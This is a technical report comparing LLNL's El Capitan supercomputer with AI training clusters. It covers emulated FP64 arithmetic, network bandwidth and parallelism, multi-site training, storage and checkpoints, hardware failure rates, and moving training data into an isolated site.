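Of the whole numbers from 0 to 503, only 408 leaves remainders of 2, 0 and 3 when divided by 7, 8 and 9, so 408 must be the answer. Larger numbers need more divisors. Double precision takes 15 or 16 divisors with 8-bit integers. Each divisor requires one matrix multiplication, so the total number of multiplications is less than half that of the original scheme.

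Świrydowicz and colleagues, who all work for AMD, measured Ozaki II on three chips. The table shows the speeds in teraflop/s for square matrices of two sizes. The emulated results use 8-bit integers on the first two chips and FP8 on the GB300, whose integer circuits are slow.

| Chip | Rows and columns | Built-in FP64 | Emulated FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 1,024 | 38 | 7 |
| AMD MI355X | 32,768 | 66 | 134 |
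| Nvidia B200 | 1,024 | 27 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 32,768 | 36 | 127 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32,768 | 1.10 | 74 |

The speedup on the GB300 is very large, partly because its built-in FP64 is so slow. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Hoefler, 2026) reports a similar speedup of up to 83 times on a B300. At 74 teraflop/s each, half a million B300s could multiply large matrices at 37 exaflop/s, about 13 times El Capitan's theoretical peak.

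Emulation helps much less with small matrices, because splitting the numbers and recombining the results takes most of the time. On the B200 and MI355X, emulation was slower than built-in FP64 for matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. Emulation also needs more memory, with about 120 gigabytes required to multiply two matrices with 40,960 rows and columns, compared with about 37.5 in built-in FP64.

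Emulated FP64 usually gave answers about as good as those from built-in FP64. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested matrices that ranged from insensitive to extremely sensitive to small errors, and with enough divisors the results stayed close to FP64 for all of them. Emulation also gave bit-for-bit identical answers on all three chips, while built-in FP64 did not. That could make it easier to check a code after moving it to a new machine.

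They did find a way to make emulation fail, by multiplying each column of one matrix by a random power of two and dividing the matching row of the other matrix by the same amount. This changes neither the true product nor the FP64 answer. But the emulation uses a single scaling factor for each row of the first matrix, so when a row contains both very large and very small numbers, the small ones lose digits. Accuracy fell even with a modest spread of powers. When the powers ranged from 2^-34 to 2^34, the answer as a whole was noticeably wrong.

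### Whether emulation is enough for physics codes

Nvidia added Ozaki-style emulation to its standard mathematics library in October 2025. NVIDIA (2026) argues that many simulations, from molecular chemistry to materials science, spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. For those programs, emulation on an AI chip could be faster than built-in FP64 on a chip designed for scientific computing.

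AMD, which is developing the MI430X, a chip with fast built-in FP64, argued for built-in FP64 over emulation at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports AMD's claim that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing work. The evidence is in the study by Świrydowicz and colleagues, where ten of the eleven programs and benchmarks, all but presumably HPL, did not depend mainly on large matrix multiplications. The ten include Laghos, the small program that represents part of MARBL's calculation.

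AMD has a commercial interest in the result, which depends on the programs it chose. Its list includes LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms, but no quantum chemistry program of the kind Nvidia has in mind. AMD's selection is more relevant to weapons physics, though, because it includes several programs that simulate moving material or particle transport.

Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, makes the most ambitious argument for emulation. He argues that most of the main calculations in scientific computing, including many now limited by memory, can be rewritten as matrix multiplications. If a program splits the numbers and reassembles the results on the chip, the extra work can happen while the chip waits for data. In his model, a B300 could reach about 135 teraflop/s of emulated FP64.

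That figure is a theoretical limit, well above the 74 to 88 teraflop/s that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured. Matsuoka had to revise the model after Nvidia engineers pointed out that it left out the extra work of splitting the numbers. The current version has exceptions. A three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common way to break a signal or field into waves, would take about five to seven times as long on a B300 as it would if memory speed were the only limit. For multiplying a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero, by a single list of numbers, Matsuoka expects built-in FP64 to remain the better choice for now.

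Radiation calculations, which take up most of the time in MARBL's fusion benchmark, involve sparse systems of equations. Emulation may not help much there, but the B300's built-in FP64 can process the data about as fast as its memory supplies it. Calculations that do more arithmetic on each byte without using large matrices are harder for the B300. In the MARBL example described earlier, each cell's matrix would be only 27 by 27, far below the size at which emulation became worthwhile in AMD's tests. A program could process many cells together, but programmers would have to write and validate new code to do it efficiently.

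On current evidence, emulation makes AI chips very good at large FP64 matrix multiplications but does not make them general replacements for El Capitan's chips. Matsuoka notes that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, has named emulation with the Ozaki scheme as its fallback for precise calculations on AI-oriented hardware. NNSA also has reason to learn emulation's limits, since its next machines, Mission and Vision, will use AI-oriented chips.

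## Networks inside and between the machines

Each El Capitan accelerator can send 25 gigabytes per second (GB/s) into the machine's network, a quarter as much as a chip in a current AI cluster. That is enough for many simulations, in which accelerators mostly exchange the outer layers of neighbouring blocks of cells. Training has to combine gradients from every copy of the model at each step, but a step can last several seconds, so a company can spread one run over sites hundreds of kilometres apart. Some companies now build for this, whereas El Capitan does all its computing in one hall.

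### What a simulation sends

A simulation that runs on thousands of accelerators divides its mesh into blocks, one per accelerator. Updating a cell requires the values of the cells around it, and at the edge of a block some of those cells belong to another accelerator. The accelerators therefore send each other copies of their outermost cells. Programmers call the layer of copied cells a halo and the swap a halo exchange.

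For a block with 100 cells on each side:

cells to compute: 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

cells to send: 6 faces × 100 × 100 = 60,000

For a block with 100 cells on each side, the accelerator sends 6% of its cells. Doubling each side to 200 cells gives it eight times as much to compute but only four times as much to send, so the share falls to 3%.

LeGendre and Bertsch (2025) report in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* that the 97.5-billion-cell simulation described earlier used 2,048 nodes on El Capitan, compared with 4,096 on Sierra. If each accelerator on El Capitan had one cube-shaped block of cells, the block would be about 228 cells on each side, with 2.6% of its cells on its faces. Sending ten double-precision numbers for each of those face cells would amount to 25 megabytes, which would take one millisecond at 25 GB/s. A step took 240 milliseconds, so ten such exchanges per step would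 use only about 4% of the time.

Some messages must involve every accelerator. For example, each accelerator can work out the longest time step that its own cells allow, but all must use the shortest one. The message is a single number, so delay matters far more than bandwidth. If accelerators compare results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, 45,000 of them need 16 rounds. At about 6 microseconds per round, that takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

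This delay is negligible if it occurs once per step. But programs usually solve the radiation equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and many of the methods need a sum over the whole machine each time. A thousand such sums would add a tenth of a second to every step, however much bandwidth the network had.

### Combining the gradients

An all-reduce combines numbers from many chips and gives all of them the result. In training, the all-reduce across the whole machine involves a very large amount of data, because it sums the chips' gradients for every weight.

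One common method arranges the chips in a ring. Suppose that four chips each have 4 gigabytes of gradients, which they divide into four 1-gigabyte pieces. In each round, every chip passes one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it. After three rounds, each chip has the complete total for one piece. Three more rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring, and by then each chip has sent 6 gigabytes. For *N* chips, the time is roughly:

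time = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × data ÷ bandwidth

The multiplier is 1.5 for four chips and 1.98 for 128, and it never reaches 2. Adding copies of the model therefore barely increases the amount of data each chip sends, but it adds communication rounds, which increase delay.

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. Suppose that each copy of the model occupied 128 chips, so that there were 128 copies. With 16-bit numbers, a full set of gradients takes up 810 gigabytes, or 6.3 per chip. Each chip has to combine its share with those of the 127 chips that hold the same part of the other copies. With a 400-gigabit port, which carries 50 GB/s, this takes:

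2 × 127/128 × 6.3 GB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 0.25 seconds

With batches of 16 million tokens, the calculations in each step would take about 7 seconds at the 35% utilization assumed earlier. El Capitan's chips are about as fast as H100s, but their network ports are half as fast, so they would need about half a second for the same exchange. Chips can start sending some gradients while they are still calculating others, which hides much of that time. El Capitan's network could handle this part of training reasonably well.

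### Bandwidth per accelerator

Modern machines have a fast network within each small group of accelerators and a slower one between groups. On El Capitan, the group is a node. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, 2025) describes links of 128 GB/s each way between every pair of the node's four APUs. In the latest Nvidia systems, the group is a rack of 72 GPUs joined by Nvidia's NVLink interconnect.

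The table gives speeds in one direction for each accelerator. The last column divides the speed between groups by the accelerator's 16-bit computing power.

| Machine | Fast group | Within the group | Between groups | Between groups, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 4 GPUs | – | 6.25 GB/s | 49 GB/s |
| El Capitan | 4 APUs | 384 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 25 GB/s |
| AI cluster with GB200 racks | 72 GPUs | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 40 GB/s |

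Sierra used EDR InfiniBand, which runs at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Each node had two such connections for its four GPUs. El Capitan uses a network called Slingshot-11 and, according to LLNL, has one 200 Gb/s port per accelerator.

Relative to computing power, El Capitan has about 60% of the newer AI cluster's bandwidth between groups, and Sierra had more than either. The larger difference is that the AI cluster's fast groups have 18 times as many accelerators as El Capitan's. The AI companies' lead in bandwidth per chip will also grow. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* advertises up to 2,400 Gb/s per GPU between racks for the Helios system, 12 times the speed of an El Capitan port.

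El Capitan connects its 64-port switches in a layout called a dragonfly. The switches form groups, and each switch has a direct cable to every other switch in its group. Longer cables join each group directly to every other group. A message to a node in another group goes to a switch in its own group that has a cable to the destination group, crosses to that group, and goes on to the destination's switch. This direct route takes at most three hops. If too many messages need the same long cable, the switches can send some of them through a third group.

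The main alternative to a dragonfly network is a fat tree, in which messages travel up through levels of switches and back down. *The HPE Slingshot 400 Expedition* (2025), from El Capitan's manufacturer, explains that a fat tree can provide more bandwidth between the two halves of a machine but costs more. A dragonfly is a sensible choice for simulations because most halo traffic goes to a few neighbours that the scheduler can often place nearby.

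AI companies are more willing to pay for full bandwidth across the whole cluster. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest clusters. Their switches can serve either 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 at 100 Gb/s. The engineers split each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection into eight and attach the parts to eight parallel networks. In each of these, a lower switch connects 256 GPUs to 256 upper switches, and each upper switch reaches 512 lower ones:

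512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs

With unsplit connections, three levels of switches would reach only 65,536 GPUs. The split design needs only two levels, so it uses fewer parts and has shorter delays. In tests, a pair of GPUs exchanged data at 770 Gb/s (about 96 GB/s), and a small message took 5 to 6.5 microseconds. With 42,000 GPUs sending at once, each still reached up to 92 GB/s.

Longer cables add to the delay, since light takes 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company built its Fairwater data centres with two storeys partly to keep the cables short.

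Large training jobs also need the network to tolerate faults, because one late transfer can hold up every chip. Araujo and colleagues' system spreads each transfer over more than a hundred paths and stops using any path that loses data. During a 50,000-GPU training job, a faulty optical part cut throughput by about 25% for a minute before the job returned to full speed. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), losing the link between a GPU and its first switch would previously have ended the job. The engineers designed the system so that very small teams could run it, which would be useful at an isolated site where every technician needed a clearance.

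### Putting the heaviest traffic on the fastest links

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to divide it. The usual methods produce very different amounts of traffic:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups combine gradients once per step.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides the matrix multiplications within each layer. The chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer.
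- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a different set of layers. Each group passes its results to the next, much as blocks of a simulation pass their faces to their neighbours.
- **Expert parallelism** puts a model's experts on different chips. In each layer that has experts, every token's numbers have to travel to the chips with the experts chosen for it and back again.

Tensor parallelism is usually the most demanding. Suppose that eight GB200 chips share each layer of a model like Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each set of results takes up 0.27 gigabytes, and the chips have to combine such a set about four times per layer. Each chip therefore sends:

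126 layers × 4 × (2 × 7/8 × 0.27 GB) ≈ 240 GB

Combining the chips' results takes about 0.3 seconds over NVLink and 2.4 seconds over the network between racks, compared with about 3 seconds for the arithmetic. The chips can't easily do other work in the meantime, because the next calculation usually needs the combined result. With pipeline parallelism, they would send only 0.27 gigabytes for the same text from one group of layers to the next, which takes 3 milliseconds between racks.

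Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the fast group and use the slower network for pipeline and data parallelism. Expert parallelism also benefits from a large fast group, but it can extend beyond it. *Agora* notes that DeepSeek-V3 used no tensor parallelism and spread its experts over 64 chips on more than one node. DeepSeek limited traffic between nodes by sending each token to experts on at most four nodes.

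On El Capitan, tensor parallelism over more than four accelerators would have to use the 25 GB/s ports. Programmers could avoid this by using more pipeline stages, but the chips would probably spend more time idle, because later stages wait for the first results to reach them.

### Why a training run might need several sites

NNSA has good reason to keep each simulation in one building. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles apart (Priyadarshini, 2025, *Microsoft Unveils Its Most Ambitious AI Infrastructure Yet*). Light needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, almost 900 times as long as a message takes within an AI cluster. A radiation solver that needed a thousand sums per step would spend more than 5 seconds of each step waiting. A training run could exchange gradients over the same distance with little delay if the link had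 enough bandwidth.

Limited access to electricity gives AI companies a strong reason to accept the extra complication of splitting training across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that US requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Several smaller sites can use spare capacity in different places. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* adds that utilities are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one multi-gigawatt site, and that the requests can proceed in parallel.

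The bandwidth requirement is large but not prohibitive. Suppose that two sites train a model the size of Llama 3 405B together. Each site first combines the gradients from its own chips, so only one set has to cross in each direction. To keep the exchange to 5% of a 7-second step, the link would need:

810 GB ÷ 0.35 seconds ≈ 2,300 GB/s, or about 19,000 Gb/s

That is far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry, but Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibres can carry about 51,000 Gb/s. For a batch of 16 million tokens, pipeline parallelism would send about 520 gigabytes in each direction instead of 810. *CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible way to train across data centres. Epoch AI prefers data parallelism because it is simpler.

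Epoch AI also analysed a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometre network. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link would have to carry 6 million Gb/s. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, including 24 milliseconds of delay from distance, and each training step about 5 seconds. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Permits for laying fibre across several states could be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

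### Synchronizing less often

A company can reduce the traffic much further by letting the sites' copies of the model diverge for a while. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy on different text for, say, 100 steps. The sites then calculate how much each weight has changed, average the changes, and use the average to update a shared copy, so they exchange data once instead of 100 times.

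*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a newer version from Google, divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, which avoids sudden bursts of traffic. A site can keep training while a fragment is in transit, and the others don't have to stop if one site fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates the bandwidth that eight data centres would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, if the chips were to spend 95% of their time computing:

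| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 3.3 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.84 Gb/s |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the first figure with the last, but about a factor of four in that reduction comes from sending numbers with fewer bits. The 60-fold reduction from the new schedule is still remarkable. A trillion-parameter model would need about 200 times as much bandwidth at the same step time, or 660 Gb/s with 16-bit numbers, which is less than the speed of one GPU's network connection at Fairwater.

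Google also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Over links of 2–5 Gb/s, training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as Google's researchers acknowledge, because anyone planning a large conventional run would install much faster links.

The effect on model quality is less certain. In Google's tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reported a worse result for a small model trained on three supercomputers that synchronized only every 1,000 steps. Communication added 6% to the running time, but the average prediction error was about 6% higher than in a run at one site. That increase is several times the loss gap in Nvidia's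 4-bit training runs. Nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale, so a company would take a risk by relying on this method for its main model.

Loose synchronization can also help within one site. If 1.2 million chips each failed once a year, one would fail every 26 seconds on average. In Google's simulations of such a cluster, eight loosely connected groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue without the failed chips.

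Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because a remote site can generate attempts without exchanging gradients. It needs fresh weights only from time to time and sends back mostly text. Sending all 671 billion weights to another site at every step of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, at one byte per weight, would have required only about 80 Gb/s. However, every such site has a copy of the weights to protect.

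### Runs that have already spanned several buildings or sites

Google trained the first Gemini model in several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one company trained at many locations, and xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a model trained at a single location.

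In the clearest long-distance test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, though this was below frontier scale. The sites used to train GPT-4.5 may have been fairly close together.

Joining nearby buildings is already routine. Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster occupies five buildings of 30 MW each (Lockwood, *Meta's GB200 cluster*, 2026). The much larger Prometheus site consists of tents, rented data centres and conventional buildings along the length of a business park in Ohio. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer of network equipment that joins GPUs in different buildings and regions. Techstrong IT gives this layer's capacity as 16 to 48 million Gb/s between each pair of regions. El Capitan's accelerators can together send only about 9 million Gb/s into their network.

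Microsoft has gone furthest in connecting distant sites. It has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites with a dedicated fibre network because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space at any single site. It also uses the network to move different kinds of work between sites, so the link alone doesn't prove that a single pretraining run has used both.

For now, a company that wanted to isolate its training could avoid long-distance links by keeping each run on one campus. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single site up to several gigawatts because it is simpler to run and can support training methods that need more communication. It expects them to use several sites at 10 gigawatts. An isolated run of that size would depend on long fibre links, which El Capitan has never needed for a simulation, and the company would have to protect the links as well as the buildings.

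## Storage, checkpoints and the data that goes in and out

The text used to train a large model takes up roughly 144 terabytes (TB) and could enter an isolated site over a one-way link in a day or two. El Capitan's shared file system could hold more than 2,000 such collections. The amount of data is therefore a weak argument against isolating AI training. A stronger argument is that AI training takes in text that strangers wrote, some training may need live websites, and a commercial model has to send its answers out. Weapons simulations, by contrast, start from small inputs, many of them already classified, and their results can stay inside the site.

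### El Capitan's two kinds of storage

El Capitan's main storage is a file system called Merced. It runs on Lustre, open-source software that splits each file across many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. LLNL gives its capacity as 359 pebibytes, or about 404 petabytes (PB). Each user can store 500 TB and apply for up to 2,000 TB. Before the machine was built, The Next Platform's *Blazing The Trail For Exascale Storage* reported plans for about 400 PB and a speed of 2.5 TB per second. The capacity matches the plan, so the speed may too.

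Sierra's file system held 154 PB and transferred data at 1.54 TB/s, according to The Next Platform. El Capitan is 19 times as fast as Sierra on HPL, but its file system is only 2.6 times as large and, if it reached its planned speed, 1.6 times as fast. Livermore storage engineers Behlendorf and Faaland (2023) had already noted in *Rabbit Storage for El Capitan* that computing speed was growing faster than storage speed or capacity.

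El Capitan has a second, faster layer of flash memory close to the processors, in modules called Rabbits. Each cabinet has eight, for a total of 704, according to Lockwood. A Rabbit contains 18 solid-state drives, including two spares, and connects directly to nearby nodes. Hill gives the capacity as 2 TB per node, or about 22.5 PB in total. LLNL's user guide lists only two Rabbits per cabinet, but it also lists 16 nodes per Rabbit, so two would serve only 32 of a cabinet's 128 nodes.

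Sierra had flash too, with a 1.6 TB drive in every node. A job could use only the drives in its own nodes, and sharing files between them was difficult. Bronis de Supinski, the chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, told The Next Platform that people didn't use these drives much. On El Capitan, a job can request private space for each node or a temporary Lustre file system that spans many Rabbits. The Flux scheduler reserves the space along with the nodes. According to LLNL, when the job ends, the software moves the job's data to Merced and frees the Rabbits for the next job. Each Rabbit also has its own processor, which can compress or analyse data while the nodes run the simulation.

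In the standard arrangement described in the user guide, each node gets only about 200 gigabytes of Rabbit space, which the system erases when the job ends. Volunteers can test the flexible version. A node has 512 gigabytes of memory, so the standard space can't hold a full copy of it.

### Storage at an AI site

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that AI sites often keep raw data in object storage. Object storage has no folders. Programs store or fetch each item whole by its identifier, which makes it fairly cheap to spread huge collections of text, images and video over many servers. Faster file systems and local drives hold the data in current use.

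| Machine | Shared file system | Speed | Local flash per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 154 PB | 1.54 TB/s | 1.6 TB |
| El Capitan | 404 PB | 2.5 TB/s (planned) | 2 TB |
| Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 2024 | 240 PB | 2 TB/s, with peaks of 7 | – |
| SAKURAONE, Japan, 2025 | 2 PB | – | 30.7 TB |

The cluster Meta describes in its Llama 3 paper had storage in the same range as El Capitan's. *SAKURAONE* (2025) describes a much smaller AI cluster with 15 times as much local flash per node as El Capitan. El Capitan and xAI's Colossus both use Lustre storage software, according to *The Data Foundation for Exascale AI and HPC*, a Lustre Collective presentation promoting Lustre.

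A simulation mostly writes large files, while a training program makes many small reads in random order because it shuffles its examples. Behlendorf and Faaland report that a training run with 1,000 parallel trainers crashed Sierra. Lustre can perform poorly under so many small requests, even when the total amount of data is modest.

Training on text requires little input data. At 4 bytes per token, the 16-million-token batch in the earlier Llama 3 example takes up 64 megabytes, and the chips need about 7 seconds to process it. That is about 9 MB/s, which a laptop's drive could supply. Meta built storage that could handle 2 TB/s partly because of checkpoints, which Meta describes in its paper as short, heavy bursts of writing.

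### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state. When a part fails, the job can restart from the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since.

In training, the state consists mainly of the weights and two running averages that the usual update rule keeps for each of them. A common arrangement is:

2 bytes (16-bit weight) + 4 bytes (32-bit main copy) + 4 + 4 bytes (two averages) = 14 bytes per parameter

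A model with 2 trillion parameters would therefore need a checkpoint of 28 TB. Adding chips doesn't necessarily make the checkpoint larger, because data parallelism uses identical copies of the model and the program has to save only one. By the same rule, Llama 3 405B would need 5.7 TB, or 0.4% of the memory of the 16,384 GPUs that trained it.

Some published figures are higher. Slides on storage hardware from EOFS (2025) give 5,120 GB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or about 29 bytes per parameter. The number comes from a 2023 presentation by VAST Data, which sells storage and so has little reason to choose a low estimate. Even at 29 bytes per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need only 58 TB.

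A simulation's state is spread over every node it uses, and scientists usually use a larger machine to simulate more cells or particles. One checkpoint on El Capitan can be at most 5.7 PB, the size of the machine's memory. Most codes save much less, because much of the data in memory is temporary and the program can recalculate it. A checkpoint of a trillion-cell mesh with 50 double-precision numbers per cell would take 400 TB.

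Checkpoint sizes for weapons codes are not public, but two unclassified runs give a range. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes a simulation of 4 trillion particles of gas and dark matter on 9,000 nodes of Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge. Each checkpoint took up 150–180 TB, less than 4% of the GPUs' combined memory.

The other run simulated plasma on El Capitan with 33 trillion particles, using a program described in *Exascale Implicit Kinetic Plasma Simulations on El Capitan* (2025). Each particle's position and velocity take six numbers. With 8 bytes per number, saving all the particles would take about 1.6 PB, more than a quarter of the machine's memory. The scientists save the full particle data only at a few points in a run. In smaller tests, on up to 2,048 APUs, writing checkpoints added 6–9% to the running time.

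A full-machine simulation's checkpoint can be about 6 to 60 times as large as that of a 2-trillion-parameter model. El Capitan's storage could easily handle the model's checkpoints.

### How often the hardware fails

The best-known failure log from a large training run is Meta's, from 2024. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72. As a yearly rate:

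16,384 GPUs × 54 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years

220 GPU and memory faults ÷ 2,424 ≈ 0.09 per GPU per year

419 interruptions ÷ 2,424 ≈ 0.17 per GPU per year

About one GPU in eleven would have such a fault in a year. Some would work again after a reset, so the share that needed replacing was probably lower.

The log is now old, and newer figures are less precise. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* reports that exascale supercomputers and large commercial AI systems typically run for a few hours between interruptions. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at AI sites as daily and sometimes hourly. To test a method, the Google simulations described earlier assumed one failure per chip per year, which is almost six times Meta's rate from all causes.

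At Meta's interruption rate, a single job on all of Colossus 2's roughly 580,000 chips would stop about every five minutes. Colossus 2 would have about 140 GPU faults a day, and an isolated site with that many would need cleared technicians and a stock of spare parts.

Some faults don't stop the job. A defective chip can return a wrong answer without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to this. If nobody notices for a while, a training run or simulation saves the corrupted data in its checkpoints, so it is safer to keep several old ones.

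### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If writing is quick compared with the time between failures, a standard approximation for the best interval is:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to write × average time between interruptions)

The table assumes an interruption every three hours and a file system that writes 2.5 TB/s, El Capitan's planned speed.

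| What the job saves | Size | Time to write | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2-trillion-parameter model | 28 TB | 11 seconds | 8 minutes |
| The cosmology run on Frontier | 160 TB | 64 seconds | 20 minutes |
| All particles in the plasma run | 1.6 PB | 11 minutes | 1 hour |
| All of El Capitan's memory | 5.7 PB | 38 minutes | 2 hours |

The results are close to the intervals used in practice. Nvidia recommends saving every nine minutes, according to the EOFS slides. The cosmology run saved after each of its 625 steps, or every 19 minutes on average over 196 hours.

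Writing checkpoints and repeating lost work would take about 5% of the time for the model, about 11% for the cosmology run, and about half for a job that saved all of El Capitan's memory, which is why local flash is so useful. On Frontier, each node wrote to its own drives first. The simulation then continued while the nodes copied the files to the shared file system and deleted old ones. They copied about 100 PB over the whole run.

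Together, the local drives of those 9,000 nodes can write 36 TB/s. If El Capitan's Rabbits are about as fast, they could save the machine's entire memory in under three minutes. That is between the 1.6 minutes ideally and 16 minutes in practice that *System-level Scalable Checkpoint-Restart for Petascale Computing* (2016) forecast for a full memory dump on an exascale machine with flash storage.

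A job interrupted every five minutes would lose about a quarter of its time even with an 11-second checkpoint, not counting the delay of each restart. AI companies therefore try to avoid restarting the whole job. Guo and Tomlinson describe one technique in which the surviving nodes redo only the part of a training step that the failed node was working on. Neither checkpointing nor this kind of recovery needs an outside connection.

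Checkpoints add to what a site has to guard. A thief who stole the 28 TB file could discard the running averages and the 32-bit copy and keep only the 4 TB of model weights. Each old checkpoint the company keeps as a backup is another copy of a nearly finished model.

### What goes into a weapons simulation

A weapons simulation starts with the shape, position and material of each part of the device. It also needs tables of material properties, such as the equations of state described earlier, and data on how neutrons react with different atoms. Scientists set other quantities using laboratory experiments and records of past nuclear tests.

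These inputs can be small. An equation-of-state table with 1,000 densities and 1,000 temperatures, and two 8-byte values for each combination, takes 16 megabytes. A hundred such tables would fit on a memory stick. The records of past tests may be larger, but they are already classified, so the laboratories keep them inside their classified systems.

The machine produces nearly all the other data. A typical simulation program, as Behlendorf and Faaland outline it, reads its input once, before the first step, and writes output after every step. The plasma simulation on El Capitan starts from a planet's magnetic field, the solar wind and an initial arrangement of particles, and can produce petabytes of output. Checkpoints are a large part of the data that simulations generate, according to Science & Technology Review.

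This is why Livermore could move El Capitan to the classified side with one of its large file systems empty. New experimental results and improved tables still have to come in, but the existing one-way link and the tapes are probably more than enough for them. Most of the people who supply this data work for the laboratories or their partners, so someone can usually ask them where a number came from.

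### What goes into pretraining

Pretraining needs far more external data. The leading American companies rarely disclose how much they use, but several developers have published token counts. The table assumes 4 bytes per token because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and many recent models have vocabularies of more than 100,000.

| Model | Tokens | Size | Time at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
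| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 59 TB | 13 hours |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta), 2025 | over 30 trillion | over 120 TB | over 27 hours |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), 2025 | 36 trillion | 144 TB | 32 hours |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia), 2026 | 20 trillion | 80 TB | 18 hours |

The last column is the time to send the tokens over a one-way link that carries 10 gigabits per second. For Qwen3:

36 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 144 × 10^12 bytes

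144 × 10^12 ÷ (1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second) ≈ 115,000 seconds, or 32 hours

A real transfer would take somewhat longer. The receiver can't request missing data over a one-way link, so the sender has to add redundant data or repeat the transmission. Sending everything twice would take less than three days, before a training run that may last months. The company could also carry in all 144 TB on 19 of the 7.68 TB drives that SAKURAONE uses.

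An isolated cluster can therefore still receive enough text to train a frontier model. Even if the true figure for such a model were ten times as high, transferring the 360 trillion tokens would take about 13 days.

The company would have to decide where to prepare the data. Developers start with much more raw text than they use, and remove duplicates, spam and low-quality pages before turning the rest into tokens. If they did this outside, only the tokens would have to cross the link, but the selection methods, which a competitor would like to have, would stay on a less protected network. They could also do it inside, but they would have to send in all the raw text, which would mostly require more time and disks.

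### Inputs that are harder to bring in

Video takes up much more space than text. Suppose a company wants to train on 100 million hours of video, compressed to 5 megabits per second. Each hour takes up 2.25 gigabytes, and the whole collection 225 PB. It would barely fit in Meta's Llama 3 storage, and sending it over the 10 Gb/s link would take almost six years. To move it faster, the company would need dozens of links or about 29,000 of the 7.68 TB drives.

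The company could also reduce the video to tokens before sending it. At 300 tokens for each second of video, the same collection would shrink to 432 TB and cross the link in four days. But the company would have to choose the encoding in advance. If its researchers later developed a better one, they would have to re-encode the original video and send everything again.

Frequent updates are easier. A trillion new tokens a day, far more than most developers could use, would take up 4 TB and transfer in under an hour. Records of how customers use the current model could arrive the same way. Guo and Tomlinson mention systems that learn continuously from live data, such as those that detect financial fraud. A delay of a few hours might matter for them but would make little difference to pretraining a large language model.

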